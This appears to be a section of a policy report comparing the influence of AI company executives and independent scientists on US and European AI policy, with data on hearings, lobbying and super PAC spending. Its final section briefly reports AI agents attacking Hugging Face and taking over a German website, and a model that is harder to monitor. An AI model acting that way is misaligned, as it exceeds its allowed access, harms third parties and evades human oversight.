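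Not all the signatories were disinterested. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks has advised xAI for a salary of one dollar, without receiving shares. The centre's large grants from Open Philanthropy were three years old, so it may not have been risking much.

Funders usually answer their critics by pointing to disclosure. Open Philanthropy published a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy and a database of its grants, which let journalists add up what it gave RAND. Congress requires less disclosure. The House makes witnesses disclose money from the federal government and foreign governments, but doesn't generally make them list gifts from companies or foundations. Even with full disclosure, legislators learn only that a conflict exists and still have to judge whether it affected the advice.

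Defenders of outside experts also argue that companies have far more at stake. At February's valuation, one Anthropic founder's shares were worth more than 200 times all the grants that Horizon received in three years. Lazzaro reported that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. AI safety groups have since begun putting large sums into elections too (Curi 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). This comparison is a good reason to be more suspicious of executives than of professors. Still, every senator knows that Dario Amodei profits from Anthropic and can allow for it, but few would know who pays the fellow who drafts the questions they ask him.

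### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest that people trust university researchers more than companies on AI, though the gap depends on the question. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers "to develop AI in the best interests of the public", and 44 per cent said the same of technology companies. Of all the organisations listed, respondents had the least confidence in Facebook.

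In 2022, researchers at the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG asked 17,193 people in 17 countries how confident they were that various institutions would develop and use AI in the public interest. Between 76 and 82 per cent had confidence in their national universities, research institutions and armed forces. About a third had little or no confidence in businesses or governments.

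In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults how confident they were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence. In a separate Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, 55 per cent gave the same answer. Experts at universities were much more likely to lack confidence than those at private companies. Employers may influence experts' opinions, or experts may choose employers they already trust.

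None of these surveys included a question about whose advice the government should follow. Someone might trust a university to build AI and still think an executive knows more about what the newest model can do. Researchers connected to the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center also reported in a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* article that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they doubted that AI scientists were careful about unintended consequences.

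## Access to the US executive branch after January 2025

Presidents choose their own advisers, so scientists who advised one administration may have no contacts in the next. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, scientists who warn of catastrophic risk lost posts, as did many other scientists and several company chiefs. In June 2026, however, Trump signed an order that gave those who warn of catastrophic risk a small part of what they had wanted.

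### What scientists had under Biden

In October 2023, President Biden set out his main AI policy in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which RAND had helped to draft. To test AI models, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards.

In April 2024 the Commerce Secretary appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had run a research team at OpenAI before founding a nonprofit, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that he had put the chance of AI ending in doom at 50%. He is the clearest example of someone who worried about AI catastrophe and got a federal post under Biden.

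Advisory committees gave such scientists much less access. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created an AI Safety and Security Board that spring to advise on AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board* lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang among the members, along with the heads of an airline and an oil company. Hinton and Bengio were not on the board. Its researchers included Fei-Fei Li, who doubts catastrophic risk, and Rumman Chowdhury, who tests AI systems for bias and other present harms.

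### The first months of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, according to Mondaq. That day the acting head of DHS dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees, with the stated aim of ending "the misuse of resources" (quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*). In March the department abolished the AI board and seven other bodies, including its general science and technology committee (DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025)). Altman and Amodei lost their seats, as did Li and Chowdhury.

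The National AI Advisory Committee lasted longer because Congress had created it by law. It was still preparing its first report to the new administration in March, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025).

Altman hardly needed the DHS board. The day after the inauguration he stood beside Trump at the White House to announce a $500 billion investment in AI, an event that Ben Smith (2025) recalled in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*

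Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy at the Paris summit in February, where Bengio presented the first full International Report. Vance said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. A year later, it declined to back the second report.

Staff at the AI Safety Institute expected to lose their jobs that month. According to the web forum post *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, *Axios* had heard that NIST, the institute's parent agency, might cut 497 positions, enough to leave the institute "gutted". Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left and later joined Anthropic. The institute survived, perhaps partly because the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, respected NIST. He had told senators that it had "some of the greatest scientists in the world" (Fortune, 2025).

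Cuts to research funding reached well beyond AI. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's academic computer science, began cancelling grants that didn't fit the administration's priorities, including work on misinformation and diversity. The administration then asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by more than half, though it wanted to protect AI spending. Researchers who study AI's present harms probably lost more than those who study catastrophic risk, many of whom have private donors.

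### The safety institute's new mission

In March 2025 NIST changed its instructions to the institute's outside research partners. Genevieve Smith (2025) objected in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the partners and told them to focus on reducing "ideological bias".

On 3 June, Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its mission was to be industry's main contact in the government, arrange voluntary tests and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. He wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025)). The statement does not mention loss of control or discrimination.

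Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). This description was generous but defensible, because testing whether models can help build weapons was a large part of what the worried scientists wanted. The centre continued this testing and expanded its agreements with developers in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

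### The order against state AI laws

State legislatures had been more receptive to outside experts than Washington, so Trump's order of 11 December 2025 threatened one of the experts' best ways to influence policy. A president can't cancel state laws by himself. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*, Trump told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify states that should lose federal broadband money because of their AI laws.

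Trump also asked his science adviser and his AI adviser, David Sacks, to draft a national law to replace the state rules. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering two months earlier. A professor who had spent years getting to know legislators in Sacramento would now have to persuade Sacks as well. Illinois still passed its audit law the following spring, despite the order.

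### The science council of 2026

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a group of outside experts who advise the White House without pay. On 25 March 2026 Trump named its first 13 members, with Sacks and the science adviser Michael Kratsios as co-chairs (White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026)). Twelve of the 13 lead, founded or invest in technology companies. They include Mark Zuckerberg, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen. The only university scientist is John Martinis, a quantum physicist with a Nobel Prize.

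Biden's list is very different. Of the 30 people named in the White House's *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors* (2021), 17 held university posts at the time, four worked for computing companies (Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Google) and three worked for other businesses. The figures below for Trump's first term come from Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026), which counts everyone who served.

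| Council | People counted | At universities | From companies | Chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 15 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Biden, 2021 | 30, including co-chairs | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| Trump, March 2026 | 13, without co-chairs | 1 | 12 | Almost all current or former |

Other ways of counting make little difference. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* left out the chairs and found 19 academic researchers among Biden's 28 members. Trump can appoint up to 11 more members, but even if all were professors, academics would make up only half the council, slightly less than their share of his first council.

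This is strong evidence that university scientists in general lost standing. It is weaker evidence that those who warn of catastrophe did, because Biden had chosen his council in 2021 to cover a range of sciences, and none of its academics was known mainly for work on AI risk. Not every AI executive benefited, either. Trump left out Altman and Elon Musk, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, and nobody from Anthropic got a seat.

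### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but he held the job for only four days. A department official told the Daily Signal only that it had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

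If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because he had worked at a safety-minded frontier developer, the opposite of what one would expect from the seat-at-the-table argument. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, so the administration was still willing to appoint someone with a long career in science.

### The order postponed in May and signed in June

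On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next day. Trump cancelled the signing about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the draft as about as mild as a federal response could be. Under the draft, developers could choose to let the government test a powerful model before release, and compulsory licences were expressly ruled out.

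Sacks had given up his daily role in AI policy by then, but he phoned Trump that morning to object. Zuckerberg and Musk also spoke to the president in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of its sources dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Musk denied pressing for the delay (PYMNTS). Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that OpenAI had supported the order.

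The most prominent outside campaign for stronger rules that week came from Trump's supporters. Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had just asked Trump to make testing compulsory.

On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gives officials up to 30 days with a model before its developer shares it with other trusted partners. The earlier plan had allowed up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Bengio and Russell had asked the Senate for testing before release in 2023, but they wanted it to be compulsory and to cover far more than hacking.

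Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* credits the revival to three officials: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and cyber director Sean Cairncross. Bessent had worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to banks. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the order was a mistake but called it a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration. An AI company's model seems to have influenced these officials more than any scientist did.

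Later that month officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. This may matter more to academics than losing a committee seat, because they can't read classified reviews. The U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) similarly argued that open findings help future researchers.

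### Posts, meetings and agreement

The well-documented loss of posts affected many kinds of experts, not mainly those who warn of catastrophe. DHS closed committees on many subjects, and the science council lost academics of every kind. NIST's new instructions discouraged research on fairness at least as strongly as research on safety, while tests for biological and chemical weapons continued. Outside specialists whose views suited the administration could still gain access. Ball, for example, was a think tank researcher before he joined the White House in 2025.

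Academics who doubt catastrophic risk also gained little access, even though officials now agreed with them more. Li lost her seat on the DHS board, and the best-known opponent of AI regulation on the science council is Andreessen, an investor rather than an academic.

Meetings are harder to compare, because scientists and officials can talk without reporters finding out. Biden met a group of specialists in San Francisco in June 2023, but the group included Li and Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in face recognition, so the meeting was not devoted to warnings of extinction. Published accounts of the May and June 2026 decisions describe calls and meetings among executives, investors and officials, and barely mention academics. This suggests that scientists had little part in those decisions, though Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington that June and may well have consulted some.

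Agreement between the executive branch and outside scientists fell furthest in 2025 and then partly returned. By June 2026 several senior officials wanted to test frontier models before release, although the scientists who had long asked for such testing held no more posts than before. By contrast, the European Commission appointed the 60 members of its scientific panel, including Bengio, in the same week that Trump signed his order.

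### Executives in and out of favour

Company executives already had good access under Biden, who joined a White House meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in May 2023. Several gained more under Trump. Zuckerberg got a seat on the science council and was heard when he objected to an order. Altman met administration officials in Washington the week Trump signed the revised order.

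Anthropic had a much harder time. Less than two weeks after the June order ruled out compulsory licensing, Lutnick imposed export controls on the company. The dispute led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Yet Anthropic's leaders had been on the guest list for the May ceremony, and Bessent's worries about Mythos had helped reopen the company's contacts with the White House. Building a frontier model did not make the administration friendly to Anthropic, but it did make the company too important to ignore, which is not true of any university department.

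### The administration's reasons

Trump usually cited competition with China. When he postponed the May order, he said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and added that he didn't want anything to get in the way of that lead. An administration official told Ben Smith that Trump became more interested in AI when he saw how much the companies could invest. Lutnick criticized the old safety institute, saying that people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation.

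Officials also suspected that people who warned about AI stood to gain from doing so. Vance said in Paris that when a large company asks for safety rules, the government should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. Sacks made the same charge against Anthropic. It is sensible to ask this about Amodei, but a company's self-interest doesn't explain why the administration should hear less from professors who own no AI shares. The same question also applies to opponents of regulation. Zuckerberg helped to delay testing that his own company would have had to undergo, and Transformer noted that ten administration officials might hold up to $43.8 million of stock in SpaceX or xAI.

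CAISI also examined Chinese models, so competition with China is a stronger argument against slowing American companies than against testing models. Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July after three months (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that the centre had no permanent leader and had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda in Chinese models (*Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI*, 2026). Khanna pointed out that Trump had assigned the centre that work in his own AI plan.

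## Measuring the reach of executives and independent scientists

Anyone comparing the reach of executives and scientists has to rely mostly on government and company records, such as witness lists, lobbying reports and election filings. These records leave out a lot, and the gaps differ between the two groups. For example, the public knows that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk spoke to President Trump before he postponed his AI order only because someone told reporters.

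### Rachel Leach's study of the Senate hearings

Hearings are the easiest kind of access to count because committees publish witnesses' names and testimony. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Richard Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. These included the July 2023 hearing with Bengio, Russell and Amodei, and others on journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. Twenty-one people gave about 15 hours of testimony.

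Leach first listed each witness's employer and the interest they represented. She then did a thematic analysis, which involves labeling short passages of a text and grouping them into recurring ideas. She concluded that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and that senators had adopted three of the industry's assumptions.

One assumption was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman told the senators that AI tools might one day help cure cancer, but that existing ones couldn't. Two months later Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Another assumption was that nobody can stop the technology. The last was that American companies are building AI on behalf of American values. Leach called this belief "AI nationalism" and said it makes strict regulation seem foreign.

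Her quotations show that senators and executives used similar language, but not who learned it from whom. For example, she quotes both Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, and Senator Cory Booker saying that the AI genie is out of its bottle, but Booker said it in May 2023, four months before Dally testified. She also gives examples of each idea instead of counting how often it came up, and she set out to find ideas that served the industry, so another reader might have found different themes in the same transcripts. Blumenthal's conduct fits her argument only partly, because he thought a pause in AI development wouldn't happen but also proposed licences and a new regulator.

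### Sorting the witnesses again

Leach's word "overwhelmingly" is easier to check. In her text, she counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, only eight of them labeled purely "Tech Industry". Five more, including Bengio and Gary Marcus, have a mixed or former industry label.

The table below sorts the 21 into executives of frontier developers, outside experts and departing insiders, with separate rows for everybody else.

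| Group | Witnesses | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives of frontier developers | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 2 | 10% |
| Executives of other technology companies | Brad Smith (Microsoft), Christina Montgomery (IBM), William Dally (Nvidia), and Zohaib Ahmed, Ben Colman and Rijul Gupta (start-ups) | 6 | 29% |
| Outside experts | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog, Jeff Jarvis | 5 | 24% |
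| Departing insiders | Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders, David Evan Harris | 4 | 19% |
| Media businesses and state government | Danielle Coffey, Curtis LeGeyt, Roger Lynch, David Scanlan | 4 | 19% |

Outside experts outnumber the executives of frontier developers by five to two, but a few doubtful cases could change that ratio. Smith's case is doubtful because Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and sold products based on its models. The four departing insiders affect the ratio more. They could count as outside experts, since none of them worked for a frontier developer when they testified. But someone who thinks a career in the industry shapes a person's opinions could count them as industry, along with Marcus and Bengio, who have both co-founded AI companies.

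| Coding rule | Industry | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Only frontier developers' executives are industry | 2 (10%) | 5 (24%) |
| Smith is also a frontier developer's executive | 3 (14%) | 5 (24%) |
| All technology executives are industry | 8 (38%) | 5 (24%) |
| The same, with departing insiders as outside experts | 8 (38%) | 9 (43%) |
| Departing insiders, Marcus and Bengio are industry too | 14 (67%) | 3 (14%) |

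Only the last rule gives the industry a majority, and it groups Saunders, who had left OpenAI and testified to warn senators about the company, with Altman. The result also depends on which hearings are counted. Excluding the sessions on journalism and deepfakes leaves 13 witnesses: five technology executives, four outside experts and four former insiders.

If anything, witness lists overstate scientists' reach, because staff like to have a professor on the panel and each witness gets about the same time to speak. Executives also meet lawmakers in settings that witness lists don't cover, such as the private dinner with Altman that Sarah West of the AI Now Institute pointed to.

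### Meetings and advisory seats

Members of Congress don't have to publish a list of the people they meet. Companies' lobbying reports name the chambers and agencies contacted, but not the individual officials, their seniority or the length of the conversation. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers that spring, as well as officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

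Records are better in Europe, where the European Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with outside organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory, which later criticised the drafting of the code of practice, used these records to count 97 meetings on AI in 2023. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12, and academics or research institutes had one. The gap is far wider than in the Senate's witness lists, and the meetings are probably a better guide to everyday access while the EU was negotiating its AI Act.

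British government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations every quarter, usually with only a few words about the subject of each meeting. The lists show that a meeting happened, but a courtesy call and a detailed negotiation can look the same in them.

Meeting records overstate the reach of companies, which employ people to arrange meetings. They also miss scientists who have been brought into government work. Bengio's secretariat for the International Report is inside a British government institute, so his everyday contact with its officials probably wouldn't be recorded as outside meetings.

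Advisory seats are easy to count, but the result mostly depends on who chooses the members. Technology executives, founders and investors dominate Trump's science council, while the EU's scientific panel excludes anyone who works for an AI provider. Seat counts therefore overstate the influence of executives in Washington and of scientists in Brussels. They can also exaggerate the importance of a seat, since Altman kept his access to Trump after losing his place on the homeland security department's AI board.

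### Lobbying

Organisations that lobby the US government must report their spending every quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024.

Even this is inexact. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report, put the same three companies' lobbying spending for the quarter at nearly $6 million. One possible reason for the difference is that a company's own report can include payments to outside lobbying firms, which also file reports, so adding all the reports together counts some money twice. The total also includes Nvidia, which sells chips and isn't a frontier developer. In the second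 quarter Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026).

The largest technology companies spend more on lobbying, but they lobby on many subjects besides AI. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI early in the year, more than one for every two members of Congress.

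Wider definitions give much larger numbers. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI at least once in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbying firms' income from AI-related work that year at almost $130 million. But these figures cover work for clients in almost every sector of the economy, many of whom use AI rather than build it.

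Lobbying totals exaggerate companies' advantage over scientists and their allies, because much of what scientists and their allies do isn't legally lobbying. A professor who briefs a senator for free doesn't have to register as a lobbyist. American charities may spend only a limited share of their budgets on lobbying, so they put most of their money into research, training and public education. The totals also don't show what the money was for. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards and export controls, and many outside experts would agree with at least some of what the company asked for.

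### Election spending

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

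*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) gives a higher total, more than $180 million, because it counts donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, including those that don't disclose their donors.

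The table compares these sums with some of the funding behind scientists' arguments. The amounts cover different periods and purposes, so they allow only a rough comparison of scale.

| Who | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | About $37 million | Federal lobbying, January 2024 to September 2026 |
| AI companies, executives and investors | More than $180 million | Gifts to political groups before the 2026 elections |
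| AI super PACs on both sides | $79 million | Spending on congressional races, 2026 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $30.1 million | Grants received, 2022 to 2024 |
| Center for AI Safety | More than $9 million | Open Philanthropy grants, 2022 and 2023 |
| Timnit Gebru's research institute | $3.7 million | Starting funds, 2021 |
| Future of Life Institute | About $665 million | Value it gave to one donor's cryptocurrency, 2021 |

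Most of these groups are small compared with the companies, but the Future of Life Institute is an exception. It valued a single gift at more than three times the total the Campaign Legal Center counted. Lack of money therefore can't explain all of the difference in access, at least for experts who warn of catastrophe.

Spending did not reliably win elections either. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future could claim that it beat an author of AI regulation even as Public First said that voters chose a candidate who wanted safeguards. In November, Leading the Future's affiliates lost their biggest competitive general election race after spending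 $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina.

Political committees can also choose races that make them look powerful. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, boasted of winning about 92 per cent of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two AI networks had also been cautious, with only 5 per cent of their direct spending going to contested general election races.

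However, a committee may influence lawmakers whose races it never enters. White thinks much of the crypto committees' power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them. Federal totals also miss some spending. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) describes the tens of millions of dollars that technology interests put into California's state races, and Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections.

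Election spending makes companies and their investors look more influential than any other measure does, since professors can't compete on it. But some of the money also helps supporters of regulation. Public First outspent its rival in the year's most expensive AI race, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Public First's spending supports part of the seat-at-the-table argument, because it shows that a successful AI company can finance people who want stricter rules, though their candidate lost that race.

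### News coverage and citations

Counts of news stories measure public attention rather than policy influence, so they overstate the influence of executives and a few famous scientists. A search for Amodei's name would find stories about Anthropic's share sale, and a search for Hinton's would find stories about his Nobel Prize. The counts may also entirely miss a nonprofit employee who rewrites a clause for a committee.

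Citations in official texts are better evidence of uptake, but they overstate the influence of academics relative to executives. Governments cite papers and reports, which scientists write as part of their job, and rarely cite a phone call or a lobbyist's suggested amendment. For example, the federal advice on open models cited Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues, whereas Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 became part of the bill without a citation. Officials may also add a citation to support a decision they have already made.

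### Why the counts don't measure influence

None of these measures reliably shows cause and effect. Politicians choose friendly witnesses and super PACs choose safe races, so success often follows contact without being caused by it. If Steinhauser is right that AI companies were spending so much because the public was demanding regulation, a rise in lobbying may even be a sign that a company is losing the argument.

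Some influence also leaves nothing to count, as when a senator doesn't introduce a bill because an aide expects the companies to block it. An expert who clearly persuaded somebody may still have made no difference if another expert would have given the same advice the following week.

Researchers can better measure influence by tracing a law's wording through its drafts. They would find the first draft containing a clause, compare its date with the dates of letters, testimony and reports, and check whether the same words appeared anywhere earlier. This works well when, as with SB 53, legislators add requirements soon after an expert report recommends them, but it can't show whether they would have added similar requirements anyway.

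Interviews with legislative staff can help show who influenced a bill. They are best done before the bill's fate is known, because people afterwards tend to remember events as more inevitable than they were. Interviewers should also ask where a clause came from before suggesting any names, since an aide may prefer to credit a Nobel laureate rather than a lobbyist. Opponents' staff are worth interviewing too, because they know which arguments turned votes against them.

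Comparing bills that had expert backing with similar ones that didn't can mislead, because ambitious bills probably attract both eminent supporters and powerful opponents. Of the three state bills that Hinton and Bengio publicly supported (SB 1047, SB 813 and New York's RAISE Act), only the RAISE Act became law, in a weakened form, while Illinois passed its audit law with much less help from famous scientists. Taken alone, these outcomes would suggest that Hinton's support hurts a bill's chances. A fair comparison would match bills by what they required, which party controlled the legislature and how hard companies fought them. States consider so many AI bills each year that there may be enough for such a comparison.

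Experiments avoid this problem by making the choice at random. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran one on access to officials for *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told randomly selected offices that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when told this.

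In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues tested whether research itself influences policy. They told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and those mayors' towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Sending letters is much easier than regulating AI companies, so a briefing on AI could have a far smaller effect. But a group such as ControlAI, which already briefs dozens of legislators, could choose at random which offices to visit first and see whether those legislators went on to sponsor or support different bills. That would mean no longer starting with the offices most likely to agree.

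## One episode compared: the AI safety alarm of July to November 2026

Between July and November 2026, outside experts, departing insiders and executives gave American politicians similar warnings about AI, sometimes in the same week. They faced the same Congress and president, so comparing their influence is fairer than comparing a professor's testimony in 2023 with an executive's phone call three years later. But this is only one case, and the groups also influenced one another.

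### From the July disclosure to Coxon's resignation

In July OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a week later more than a thousand AI company employees asked for a way to pace development. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said in late July that he had already been working on AI legislation "for quite a while", according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026).

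Most of his colleagues showed less interest. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), published on 4 September, described politicians as swamped with work other than AI bills. That week the public had learned that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which is much harder to monitor than earlier models. The main exceptions in Congress were Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, who had just announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

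Four days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. According to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his shares when he left. But he had spent three years in total at Anthropic and OpenAI. He accused both companies of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

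Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Reuters found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from company staff and included lawmakers who rarely say much about AI. But a senior Democrat on one House committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

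On 10 September Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Sam Altman to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess the company's models. Both cited the attack on Hugging Face (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026)).

### The executives' calls for rules and a slowdown

The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory national safety rules. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it. Stan pointed out that OpenAI had built its proposal around requirements it said it already met, while a political committee funded by its president was campaigning against state regulation. Dario Amodei asked for more than OpenAI had and became one of the best-known people calling for AI development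 to slow down.

President Trump replied to the industry on 14 September, in the post in which he called the danger a hoax. He asked when anyone had ever seen "the Leaders of an Industry call for Regulation" that could bankrupt them. The executives had evidently got his attention, but he treated their request as a reason for suspicion.

### The briefing, the letter and the blocked bill

On 16 September, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra of METR briefed senators behind closed doors at Sanders's invitation. The session was planned to last an hour, with no speakers listed from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, and the topics included a pause in AI development. Afterwards, Hinton warned that perhaps a year remained to set limits on AI, according to HuffPost Greece (2026).

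Sanders had described the briefing as bipartisan, but published accounts name the speakers and not the senators who came. It is therefore unclear whether Hinton was talking to undecided Republicans or mostly to people who already agreed with Sanders.

The same day, 20 organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders the letter asking for binding federal standards and compulsory audits. The signatories included the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set the standards. They cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts", but didn't mention Hinton or any scientific report. None of the five individuals, who included Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Bores, listed a university affiliation.

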